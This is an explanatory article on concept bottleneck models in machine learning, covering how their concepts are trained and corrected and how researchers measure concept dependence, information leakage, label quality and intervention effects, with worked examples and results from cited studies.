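# Measuring concept quality and concept dependence in concept bottleneck models

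## Concept bottleneck models and what is asked of their concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes predictions in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts that people can name, such as "black wings" or "bone spurs", and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. The numbers in an ordinary image classifier's intermediate layers have no names, but a CBM has one layer with a number for each concept, so a person can read that layer and change any entry they disagree with. This is useful only if each number represents the concept it is named after, and good accuracy on both steps does not establish that.

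Researchers built models of this kind in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* with a simple method. They resize one layer of an existing network to have as many units as there are concepts, and add a training penalty that encourages each unit to match the label of its concept. The literature has grown quickly since, and Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) survey more than 100 CBM papers in *What’s in the Bottle?*, over 80% of them about images only. They find no standard protocol for measuring whether a concept is based on the right evidence in the input, or whether it carries information it should not.

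### From photograph to species

The standard test dataset is Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers without birding expertise marked each photograph for 312 yes/no attributes, and they sometimes disagreed, for example over whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues resolved these disagreements by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even a crow whose wings are out of sight. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left the 112 concepts that later papers commonly use.

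Given a photograph of a crow, the model's concept encoder *g* turns the pixels *x* into 112 concept values, such as a high value for "black wings" and a low one for "red belly". The label predictor *f* then turns these values into a score for each of the 200 species. The prediction is ŷ = *f*(*g*(*x*)), so *f* receives information about the photograph only through the concept layer. In the 2020 bird model, *g* is a large pretrained image network and *f* is a single linear layer. The score for "crow" is therefore a weighted sum of concept values, and anyone can see how much each concept contributed.

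A person can also perform an intervention, which means overwriting a concept value, usually with the true one, and running the label predictor again. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak. Changing its size from "medium" to "large", with everything else left alone, may change the answer from crow to raven. Koh and colleagues also tried interventions on knee X-rays, which radiologists had described with ten clinical concepts and graded for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Supplying the true values of two concepts cut the root mean square error of the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. An intervention changes a number inside the model and not the knee, so a large effect does not mean that bone spurs cause arthritis.

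### Independent, sequential and joint training

There are three usual ways to fit the two parts. Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and, separately, fits the label predictor to the true concepts. The two parts meet only at test time, when *f* has to work from predicted concepts for the first time. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits *f* to the encoder's predictions, so that *f* can adjust to the encoder's usual errors. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

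total loss = L_task(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

Here *y* is the true species, *c*ⱼ is the true label of concept *j*, and λ is the weight on concept supervision. When λ is zero, the concept labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary network. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knee data and 0.01 for the bird data.

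On the birds, their joint model misclassified 19.9% of test photographs. The independent model misclassified 24.0%, the sequential model 24.3%, and a standard network without concept labels 17.5%. The joint model's concepts looked slightly better too, wrong 3.1% of the time against 3.4% for the other two CBMs. (Absent concepts outnumber present ones by roughly nine to one, so a model that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time.)

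Joint training appears to improve these numbers without a drawback, but it also lets errors in predicting the species feed back into the encoder, which can shift concept values towards whatever helps predict the species. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 on the knee data, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. They concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy together are not enough to predict how well interventions will work.

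### Hard, soft and logit concepts, and concept embeddings

CBMs also differ in what the encoder passes to the label predictor. A hard CBM passes on each concept as 0 or 1. A soft CBM passes on a probability. A logit CBM passes on the logit ℓ, an unbounded score that the function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) would convert to a probability. Suppose two photographs get logits of 2 and 4 for "black wings". The corresponding probabilities are 0.88 and 0.98, which both round to 1. The label predictor of a hard CBM therefore receives the same value for both birds, while that of a soft or logit CBM receives different values and can use the difference, whatever it reflects. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, also use the names to indicate the training regime, with independent training for hard CBMs and joint training for soft and logit CBMs.

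The choice affects interventions, because a photograph has no "true logit" to substitute for the predicted one. Koh and colleagues instead used the 95th percentile of the concept's training logits if the concept was present and the 5th percentile if it was absent. They also intervened on related bird concepts together, because a person who can see the wing will name its colour rather than answer separate yes/no questions about red, black and brown.

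A concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept a whole vector. For every concept the network computes two vectors from the image, *v*⁺ for "present" and *v*⁻ for "absent", and from the pair it computes a probability *p* that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives the mixture

*v* = *p* · *v*⁺ + (1 − *p*) · *v*⁻

Suppose the model gives "black wings" a probability *p* of 0.1, but an expert knows that the wings are black. The expert sets *p* to 1, which changes the label predictor's input for that concept from 0.1*v*⁺ + 0.9*v*⁻ to *v*⁺. During training, a procedure called RandInt makes such corrections at random so that the label predictor learns to respond to them.

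Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed CEMs for tasks where the concepts don't carry enough information to determine the label. One of their tests uses 6 yes/no concepts to sort celebrity photographs into 256 classes. The concepts have only 64 possible combinations, so no hard CBM could tell all the classes apart. Researchers call a concept set complete when the true concepts are enough to determine the task label, so this set is incomplete. The vectors in a CEM make up for the missing information by carrying more than a yes or no. They also make interventions harder to interpret, because the expert chooses which vector is passed on but doesn't control its contents, and even *v*⁺ is still computed from the image.

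### Meaningful, sparse and independent

Researchers differ in what they require of concepts. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, want them to be accurate, free of leaked information, disentangled (altering one concept in the input should not change the prediction of another) and free of unwanted correlations. Knab and colleagues emphasize sparsity and completeness. Most of these criteria amount to requiring that concepts be meaningful, sparse and independent.

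The value of a meaningful concept changes with the thing it names, which agreement with the labels does not guarantee. The value of "black wings" should depend on the wings and should not also encode something else.

Sparsity concerns how many concepts determine a prediction. With 112 concepts and 200 species, a linear label predictor has 22,400 weights, and the score for each species is a sum of 112 terms. Even though each term is named, that is too many for a person to follow as an explanation of why the model predicted "crow". Designers can enforce sparsity in the concept values or in the weights of the label predictor, and Knab and colleagues report that few studies compare the two. Sparsity can also reduce completeness, because removing a concept may remove information needed for the prediction.

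Independence is the difficult requirement, because the features of real birds are correlated and so their concepts cannot be strictly independent. The purpose of the requirement is that someone who reads the value for "black wings" should learn about the wings and not the beak, and someone who corrects that value should not change anything else.

### Dependence in the world and dependence that the model adds

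Some concepts depend on each other logically. For example, a black wing is also a dark wing, and a wing that is red all over is not black. Other dependence comes from biology, since a bird with black wings is more likely than most to have a black tail. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) found that the true labels of the ten CUB concepts most informative about the species are highly correlated. The majority vote strengthens this dependence by giving every bird of a species the same labels. The species then determines all 112 labels, so the training data can contain at most 200 of the 2¹¹² conceivable combinations, one for each species.

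A model can also add dependence between concepts beyond what is in the data. In the same paper, the researchers trained two CBMs on a toy dataset with three concepts that were independent by construction. One model passed on concept probabilities and the other passed on logits. Their concept and task accuracies were nearly the same, but the correlations among their learned concepts differed markedly. Since the true concepts were independent, any real correlation among the learned ones came from the models.

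When the true concepts are correlated, the learned concepts should be correlated to the same degree, and only the excess is a fault. Suppose that of 100 birds, 40 have both black wings and a black tail, 40 have neither, 10 have only the wings and 10 have only the tail. The correlation between the two true labels is 0.6, so a hard CBM that labels every bird correctly will have learned concepts with a correlation of exactly 0.6. To reduce that to zero while still getting every tail right, the model would have to get the wings wrong on at least 30 of the 100 birds.

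### Entropy, mutual information and ROC AUC

Correlation can miss some of that excess because it detects only linear relationships. Suppose one variable is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second records whether the first is zero. The first completely determines the second, but their correlation is zero. Much of the work on CBMs therefore uses measures from information theory.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 because the result is certain. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The general formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each.

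Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a friend sees a fair coin land and reports the result. If the friend is always right, the report carries 1 bit about the coin. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, whichever side comes up, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the report carries 0.53 bits. If the friend is reporting on a different coin, the mutual information is zero. For the 100 birds above, knowing the wings gives 0.28 bits about the tail.

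ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. If a device scores coin tosses, with higher scores when heads is more likely, its ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen heads toss has a higher score than a randomly chosen tails toss, with ties counting as half. A perfect device gets 1 and a guessing device gets 0.5. The friend who is wrong one time in ten gets 0.9, and the true wing label gets 0.8 as a predictor of the tail. Mutual information is hard to estimate when a concept is a continuous value or a vector, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues train a small network to predict one concept from another and use its ROC AUC on test data instead.

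### What counts as leakage

Leakage is information in a learned concept beyond what its true label carries. If C is the true label of a concept, Ĉ is the value the model learned for it, and Y is the species, then concepts-task leakage occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) is greater than I(C; Y), that is, when the learned value carries more information about the species than the true label does. If the 200 species are equally common, identifying one takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and a yes/no label can supply at most 1 bit. A soft "black wings" value that supplies 3 bits about the species therefore contains at least 2 bits of leakage.

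Interconcept leakage is the same kind of excess, but about other concepts. Parisini and colleagues compare the mutual information between two learned concepts with that between their true labels. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, instead uses the information one learned concept carries about the *true* label of the other. These slightly different definitions both use the true labels as the baseline, so dependence between concepts that exists in the birds themselves does not count as leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that some leakage is useful when the concept set is incomplete.

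A model can therefore represent dependence between concepts without leaking. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) offers some evidence for this from a CBM that models those dependencies explicitly. The CBM's accuracy rose when the researchers replaced all of its predicted concepts with the true ones. Accuracy should drop in a model that relies on leaked information, and it did drop sharply in one of the comparison models.

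### How leakage came to light

The definitions came after the discovery. In 2021 two groups showed that concepts could be accurate and still carry information nobody had intended.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained CBMs on the knee X-rays with only one concept in the bottleneck. Such a model should do about as well as a predictor that receives the true value of that concept, but the joint models did far better. Their root mean square error on the arthritis grade ranged from 0.44 to 0.50 across the ten concepts, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for predictors given the true concept. With the tenth concept alone, the joint model's error was 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten. The independent and sequential models performed much more like the predictors given the true concept.

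The same study also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an output. Under both independent and joint training, the maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker because the researchers suspected that saliency methods may not suit CBMs, and because all images of a species share the same labels, so any feature that identifies the species also predicts the wing label.

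Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training for the extra information and suggested that independent training might be the only safe choice. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, then found leakage without joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". Both labels were false for every remaining image, so they held no information. They then fixed the encoder and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. The network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

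A classifier's probability for "is 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it carries information about the digit's shape even when none of the images is a 4. The "is 4" values had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The soft values carried more information than the labels, although the encoder's training did not reward helping to predict odd or even.

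Another experiment measured the leak by training models to predict whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, with bottleneck concepts for only the first two. When exactly one of those two is positive, the answer depends on the third, so a network given the true labels for the two concepts reached a ROC AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained CBM reached 0.999. Each of its two concepts predicted the missing one with a ROC AUC of about 0.75, while a concept with no leakage would have scored 0.5.

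Mahinpei and colleagues also tried two obvious repairs. Adding a spare, unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not keep extra information out of the labelled ones. Removing the correlations between concept representations also failed, because uncorrelated values can still share information. They were cautious even about hard concepts, because they found that a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts, drawn at random, can together capture a good deal about the data. Under the later definition, this result need not be leakage, since a hard value that always matches its label carries exactly the same information as the label. It is still a reason for caution about the labels themselves, because enough of them together can describe an image in detail, whatever they are called.

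## Checking the concept labels before training

Before training a concept bottleneck model, an evaluator can use the labels alone to measure how strongly the concepts depend on each other and how accurately any model could predict the answer from them. Both checks take little compute because neither uses the images.

### A baseline for dependence

The first check measures the dependence between every pair of true concepts. Correlation is the simplest measure. Parisini and colleagues use normalised mutual information, which divides the mutual information of two concepts by the geometric mean of their entropies:

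normalised MI = I(C₁; C₂) / √(H(C₁) · H(C₂))

The division makes values for rare and common concepts comparable. A concept present in 10% of photographs has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so it can share at most 0.47 bits with any other concept. Two such concepts that always appear together share all 0.47 bits. Their normalised value is 1, the same as for two common concepts that always appear together, while unrelated concepts get 0.

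The two measures have different scales. For the 100 birds described earlier, the correlation between black wings and a black tail is 0.6, but the normalised mutual information is only 0.28, so a low value can still indicate substantial dependence. Pairwise values also understate dependence in larger groups. If every bird is small, medium or large, and the three sizes are equally common, any two of these labels have a normalised mutual information of only 0.27, even though two of them together always determine the third.

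The baseline should come from the same images as the later dependence scores because it should describe that particular dataset, including its chance correlations, rather than birds in general. The majority vote leaves CUB with only 200 distinct cases, one for each species. With so few cases, two attributes that are unrelated in nature would typically show a correlation of about 0.07 in either direction, and the 112 concepts form 6,216 pairs in which this can happen.

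### Whether the true concepts determine the answer

The second check is to train label predictors on the true concepts and measure their accuracy on held-out cases. Parisini and colleagues call the result the reference accuracy and recommend starting with a linear predictor, then trying more flexible ones.

One of their datasets, dSprites, shows where the numbers come from. Each image contains a square, an ellipse or a heart, and five yes/no concepts describe its shape, size, rotation and position. There are eight classes. The class of a square or an ellipse depends on its size and rotation, while the class of a heart depends on the two position concepts. Without the position concepts, a predictor can still classify every square and ellipse but has to guess among four classes for each heart. It should be right 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 75% of the time, and the measured accuracy was 74.9%. The researchers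 removed concepts from other datasets in the same way:

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts kept | Accuracy with all concepts | Accuracy with those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 8 | 3 of 5 | 1.000 | 0.749 |
| 3dshapes (rendered objects) | 12 | 4 of 6 | 1.000 | 0.655 |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 22 of 112 | 1.000 | 0.836 |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 2 | 10 of 18 | 0.999 | 0.840 |

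Accuracies in different rows are not directly comparable, because 84% is much easier to reach on a yes/no question about skin lesions than on 200 species. The perfect score on CUB is also largely due to the majority vote, which gives each species one fixed pattern of labels. A predictor can therefore identify every species as long as no two share a pattern. If the species are equally common and the predictor makes no avoidable mistakes, an accuracy of 0.836 means that the 22 remaining concepts form about 167 distinct patterns. It does not mean that the features visible in a single photograph would identify the bird.

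A linear predictor can fail even when the concepts are complete. It adds up a separate contribution from each concept, so it cannot represent a concept whose effect on the answer reverses depending on another concept. Suppose a bird belongs to species A if it has exactly one of two markings, and to species B if it has both or neither. A linear predictor can get at most three of the four combinations right, while a small neural network can get all four. When Parisini and colleagues added interactions between concepts to the rules for two datasets, the accuracy of a linear predictor fell from 1.000 to 0.807 on dSprites and to 0.859 on 3dshapes. On CUB and HAM10K, a linear predictor was already nearly perfect.

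Comparing the predictors therefore distinguishes two problems. If a flexible predictor does well and a linear one does not, the concepts are complete but the label predictor must be more flexible. If every predictor does badly, the concept set is probably incomplete. Both problems make leakage more likely in a trained model. When the set is incomplete and nobody can supply more concepts, Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model.

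### Forty concepts for 158 classes

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an incomplete concept set. The study compared six supervised models on three datasets, each trained with three random seeds and the same kind of image network. The three hard models are an autoregressive CBM, which predicts the concepts one after another, using earlier predictions for later ones, and two stochastic CBMs, which model how the concept scores vary together. The three soft models are an ordinary CBM, a CEM and a minimal CBM, which adds noise and a training penalty to keep extra information out of the concept values.

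The researchers needed datasets with both concept labels and outlines of the relevant image regions. Besides CUB, they used PartImageNet, with 24,067 images, 158 classes and 40 concepts, and a subset of Pascal-Part with 4,737 images, 20 classes and 89 concepts. In both, the concepts are parts of objects. The task accuracies were as follows:

| Dataset | Hard models | Soft models | Ordinary network |
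|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

On PartImageNet, all six models predicted the concepts with 98% or 99% accuracy, so poor concept prediction does not explain the hard models' results. The concepts themselves are too coarse to identify the class reliably. They are 40 parts, such as "Quadruped Head" and "Car Side Mirror", that belong to only 11 kinds of object. Someone who knew only the kind of object and guessed the class would be right about 7% of the time if the classes were equally common. A predictor given all the true concepts reached about 12% accuracy.

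The soft models exceed that figure by about 60 percentage points. Their label predictors get information about the image only through the concept layer, so the soft models must be leaking. A person who reads a high value for "Quadruped Head" learns that the image shows a four-legged animal's head, while the label predictor can use the same value to help decide which animal it is. A more flexible predictor might score somewhat above 12% using the true concepts, but it could not distinguish two species whose photographs show the same parts.

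A model that clearly exceeds the reference accuracy must be leaking, but staying below it does not rule out leakage. On CUB the reference accuracy is 100%, so no model could exceed it. The minimal CBM had the highest task accuracy, 74%, although only 72% of its concept predictions were correct, fewer than if it had always answered "absent". The Pascal-Part results are harder to interpret because, although the hard models again did worse than the soft ones, Alshami and colleagues found that hard models can be difficult to optimise. Low accuracy alone therefore does not show that the concepts are incomplete.

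### Wrong, missing and subjective labels

Both checks assume that the labels are correct, and often they aren't. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed the datasets in 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020. CUB appeared in 72 of them, more than three times as many as any other dataset. The researchers marked six of the ten most common datasets as having noisy concept labels, five as having missing labels and eight as having subjective concepts. A missing label can look like a negative one. In the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, for example, some findings are recorded as "not mentioned", which does not mean the patient didn't have them.

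Label noise can make a good model look bad. If annotators mislabel 10% of the wings and 10% of the tails at random, a correlation of 0.6 between the real features falls to about 0.38 between the labels. A model that learned the real features would have concepts with a correlation of 0.6, and an evaluator who compared this with the noisy baseline would wrongly conclude that the model had added dependence. Noise also lowers the reference accuracy, so a complete concept set can appear incomplete.

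The majority vote in CUB removes much of this noise, but it also labels some photographs with features they don't show. Alshami and colleagues warn that this can lead a model to memorise the typical labels of each species. The vote also makes the reference accuracy look better, so only comparing the labels with the photographs would reveal the problem.

### Synthetic data with known concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues built two generators of synthetic data to separate flaws in the labels from flaws in the models. The first draws fictional robots, which a model must sort into two types, Glorps and Drents. Nine yes/no concepts describe a robot's body parts, and the researchers choose the rule that links the parts to the type. They can also make a part rare, make it hard to see, or leave it out of the labels.

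In one experiment, the researchers left four of the ten varieties of foot out of the training data. The rule depended on whether a foot was flat or pointy, but people who had seen only the training robots might instead list the six varieties they had found. The researchers therefore replaced the single foot-shape concept with these six. For robots like those in training, the six concepts are enough to tell whether a foot is flat or pointy. But 40% of the test robots had an unfamiliar foot, for which all six concepts were false. Even with every concept set to its true value, the CBM classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. With the original foot-shape concept, it classified 91% and 93% correctly.

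A completeness check on the training data alone would miss this problem, so the check needs cases like those the model will be used on. Leakage did not make up for the missing information either. The researchers tested a CEM and two other designs that pass on information beyond the listed concepts, and none outperformed an ordinary network, even with perfect corrections. The CEM's vectors did contain the shape of the unfamiliar feet, since a small classifier trained on those robots could recover it with 99% accuracy, but classifiers trained on the familiar feet reached only 30% to 90%. The extra information that helped soft models on PartImageNet may therefore help little when new cases differ from the training data.

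The second generator produces images of completed Sudoku boards with handwritten digits, and the task is to classify each board as valid or invalid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid exactly when all 27 are true. This makes the concepts complete, and a linear predictor is enough because it only has to check whether the 27 values add up to 27. On clear images, with a target of 99% accuracy on the boards a model handled on its own, a standard CBM could handle about 80% of boards and an ordinary network only about 3%.

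Even with a complete set of concepts, a model can fail by mispredicting them. If it mispredicted each Sudoku concept 1% of the time, independently of the others, it would reject 24% of valid boards. These benchmarks are much simpler than real tasks, and Skirzyński and colleagues intend them for diagnosing failures, not ranking models.

### Checking relevance without concept labels

Many recent CBMs have no concept labels. A language model proposes the concepts, and a vision-language model, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space, scores how well each concept matches each image. A CBM's accuracy may not show whether its concepts make sense. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) reached over 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of the ImageNet photograph collection using random strings of letters as concepts. Their concept encoder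 and label predictor were both linear, and two linear steps in a row amount to one. With enough concepts, the model can therefore work like an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called.

They propose a relevance test that needs images and a vision-language model but no trained CBM. For each image, the test:

1. scores every concept by its similarity to the image and puts the scores on a standard scale;
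2. keeps the 100 highest scores and converts them into proportions that add up to 1;
3. calculates the entropy of those proportions, and averages it over all images.

Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out. Tapli and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the maximum for 100 concepts is 4.61, reached when all the scores are equal. A second version of the measure first averages the scores within each class, to test whether the concepts suit both the images and the task.

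With the vision-language model SAIL, the test worked well on ImageNet photographs. Concepts written by GPT-3 had an entropy of 3.66, equivalent to about 39 equally active concepts. Terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law scored 4.50, equivalent to about 90, and random strings scored 4.57. The difference was smaller on CUB, where the true bird attributes scored 4.31 and the Roman-law terms scored 4.49.

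Results with other vision-language models were less convincing. With CLIP, a common choice for such CBMs, the Roman-law terms scored better on CUB (4.42) than the true attributes (4.46). Tapli and colleagues describe the separation between relevant and irrelevant concepts as consistent, but in the image-by-image version the Roman-law terms scored better in 4 of the 12 combinations of dataset and vision-language model. Entropy depends on how concentrated the scores are, not on whether the highest-scoring concepts are in the image.

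The researchers also used the test to clean up a list in which 25% of entries were random strings. Only 17.9% of the entries it removed were random strings, less than their share of the list. Anyone who uses the test should therefore score some deliberately irrelevant words with the same vision-language model and check for a clear gap between their scores and those of the concepts. Even then, a set of relevant concepts can be incomplete, as the part names in PartImageNet are.

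## Changing concept values to test whether the prediction uses them

A model trained with a complete set of relevant concepts may still not use them as intended. An evaluator can check this by correcting the model's concept values and measuring the effect on task accuracy. If the label predictor uses the "black wings" value as information about the wings, replacing a wrong value with the true one should improve its predictions on average.

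### How the test works

The test needs a trained model and test images with concept labels:

1. Choose an order in which to correct the concepts.
2. Replace the first concept's predicted value with the true one in every test image, run the label predictor again and record the task accuracy.
3. Correct the next concept as well, keeping the earlier corrections, and continue until every value is true.
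4. Plot task accuracy against the number of concepts corrected.

The order of corrections, often called the policy, changes the shape of the curve but not its end point, so curves for two models are comparable only under the same policy. Koh and colleagues used one fixed order for the knee X-rays, which they worked out on separate validation data. For the birds, they corrected groups of concepts in random order, so many corrections were irrelevant to the bird in question and accuracy rose substantially only after several groups had been corrected. Skirzyński and colleagues pick the concepts whose values are most likely to change the prediction, which should make the curve rise sooner.

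With 112 concepts, a policy that tried every remaining concept before each correction would need 6,328 trials for a single image. Parisini and colleagues list this amount of computation among the test's drawbacks and use a random order, chosen anew for each image.

The corrections also have to be ones a person could make. The majority vote assigns labels to wings even when they are out of sight, so Koh and colleagues corrected a bird concept only if the photograph showed the relevant part. They still considered their bird results optimistic, because real experts make mistakes and birds of the same species do not all look alike.

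### Corrections in a logit model

In a logit CBM, corrections use the substitutes introduced earlier, which are the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". Suppose these are 4 and −7 for "black wings". For a black-winged bird, the correction then raises a mistaken score of −1 to 4, but it also lowers a score of 6 to 4, although the model was already right.

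The percentiles are arbitrary and can fail for rare concepts. If fewer than 5% of training images show a concept, and the encoder scores those images above all others, the 95th percentile is the score of an image without the concept. The rarest CUB concepts are close to this limit, since they occur in only ten of the 200 species.

Interventions helped the joint and sequential bird models less than the independent one, and Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentiles were partly responsible. So they trained another joint model whose label predictor received probabilities, which an expert can set directly to 0 or 1. Interventions worked better on this model, but its error without interventions was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the logit version.

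### Rising, flat and falling curves

A rising curve means the label predictor makes better predictions from the true values than from the predicted ones. On the knee X-rays, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the other two CBMs before any corrections and the most accurate after all ten. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, so each correction made its input more like its training data.

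The slope depends on more than concept quality. When Koh and colleagues replaced the knee model's small neural label predictor with a linear one, corrections helped less, even in the independent and sequential models, whose concept predictions stayed the same. They could not explain why. Some newer models also revise related concepts after each correction, which can make their curves steeper.

A slow rise is not necessarily a sign of leakage either. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) compared hard CBMs with models trained under a penalty on excess information. The hard CBMs started with far lower accuracy and improved slowly over the first few corrections, but became highly accurate once most of the concepts were correct.

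A flat curve has several possible causes. The concepts may provide little information about the answer, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found on two of its datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D. The predicted concepts may already be correct, which leaves nothing to improve. Or the label predictor may be getting its information from somewhere else. The reference accuracy and the concept accuracy help identify the first two cases.

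An accuracy curve that falls as concepts are corrected is the clearest warning. Suppose a soft CBM has to tell crows from ravens using only the concept "black wings", which is true of both. Its encoder gives crows a value of 0.6 and ravens 0.9. Both values count as "present", so the concept accuracy is perfect, and the label predictor separates the species by checking whether the value exceeds 0.75. If an evaluator corrects every value to 1, the model classifies all the crows as ravens, and with equal numbers of each its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The correction removed information about the species that the true concept label doesn't contain.

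Parisini and colleagues conclude that poor performance under intervention always indicates leakage. This assumes that the labels are right and that the substitute values suit the label predictor. In a logit model, choosing a bad percentile for the substitute value could also lower accuracy.

### The intervention score

Parisini and colleagues summarise the end of the curve in a single number:

intervention score = reference accuracy − accuracy after all concepts are corrected

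The score subtracts from the reference accuracy of a label predictor of the same kind, rather than from 1, so it does not count errors that the label predictor would make anyway as leakage. It does not depend on the order of corrections. For a successfully trained hard CBM, the score is zero by construction, because the label predictor of a hard CBM, in the paper's terminology, is also trained on true concepts.

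The researchers used the score to compare pairs of models that looked almost identical on ordinary measures. TabularToy is a numerical dataset with three yes/no concepts. The reference accuracy was 1.000 on all three datasets, so the last column is 1 minus the score.

| Dataset and model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
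| TabularToy, logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 | 0.699 |
| dSprites, logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| dSprites, logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 | 0.861 |
| 3dshapes, soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 3dshapes, soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 | 0.326 |

In the most striking pair, trained on 3dshapes, both models had concept and class accuracies of 100.0%. When all concepts were set to their true values, the first model's class accuracy stayed at 100.0%, but the second's fell to 32.6%. The second model's predicted concept values were already on the correct side of 0.5, so the corrections only moved values such as 0.8 to 1 or 0.2 to 0. Its label predictor must therefore have depended on differences that the concept labels do not record, even though the concepts were complete and their true values were enough to determine the class. The two models'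 training differed only in the weight on concept supervision, which was ten times lower for the second.

The score and the curve can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.85 while the reference accuracy is 1.00. The curve looks good, but the score is 0.15. If the concepts are incomplete and the reference accuracy is 0.75, a leaking model could start at 0.95 and fall to 0.75. Its score would be zero, even though the fall reveals the leakage. An evaluator should therefore report the starting, final and reference accuracies together.

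Skirzyński and colleagues also compare CBMs with an ordinary network that has no concepts. If that network's accuracy is 0.90 and a CBM reaches only 0.85 even after a person has corrected every concept, the CBM offers no gain in accuracy.

### Why a good curve can hide leakage

Suppose the model for crows and ravens gets a second concept, "large", which is true only of the ravens. The encoder still gives "black wings" a value of 0.6 for crows and 0.9 for ravens, but the label predictor now relies mainly on "large". The model still classifies every bird correctly after both corrections, so the curve stays at 100% and the intervention score is zero, even though the species can still be inferred from the "black wings" value.

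Parisini and colleagues therefore describe the test as having perfect specificity but poor sensitivity as a detector of leakage. The test also does not show which concept leaks, or whether the extra information is about the task or other concepts. They use the intervention score as a benchmark for more detailed leakage scores.

The test is unreliable for concept embedding models (CEMs). Correcting a concept selects a vector that is still computed from the image, so if that vector also encodes the species, the correction passes on the species. Parisini and colleagues found that CEMs with severe leakage could still have an intervention score of zero.

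Training with RandInt can make this worse. Its random corrections select the vector that matches the concept's true label, so the network can learn to put more information about the answer in that vector than in the other. When an expert corrects a concept, the correction then gives the model more information about the answer, and accuracy rises for a reason unrelated to the concept's meaning. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and detected it on two of five datasets, including CUB.

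### Supplying wrong values on purpose

Replacing a model's predicted concept values with correct ones reveals little when the model already makes few mistakes. A second test is to replace them with wrong values, which should harm predictions that depend on the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this on CUB and on celebrity photographs. They tested hard CBMs, soft CBMs, CEMs and hybrid CBMs (which add unlabelled units to the concept layer).

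The CEMs lost little accuracy when a few concept values were wrong, but their accuracy fell as the number of wrong values grew. The hard and soft CBMs were more sensitive to wrong values. In the hybrid models, wrong values barely changed accuracy and correct values barely improved it, so most of the useful information probably came through the unlabelled units.

The researchers present the CEMs' tolerance as an advantage, because real experts make mistakes. They also suggest that the "incorrect" vectors may still carry information about the task, in which case the tolerance is partly a result of leakage. Users may welcome the tolerance, but it means that the prediction depends less on what they enter.

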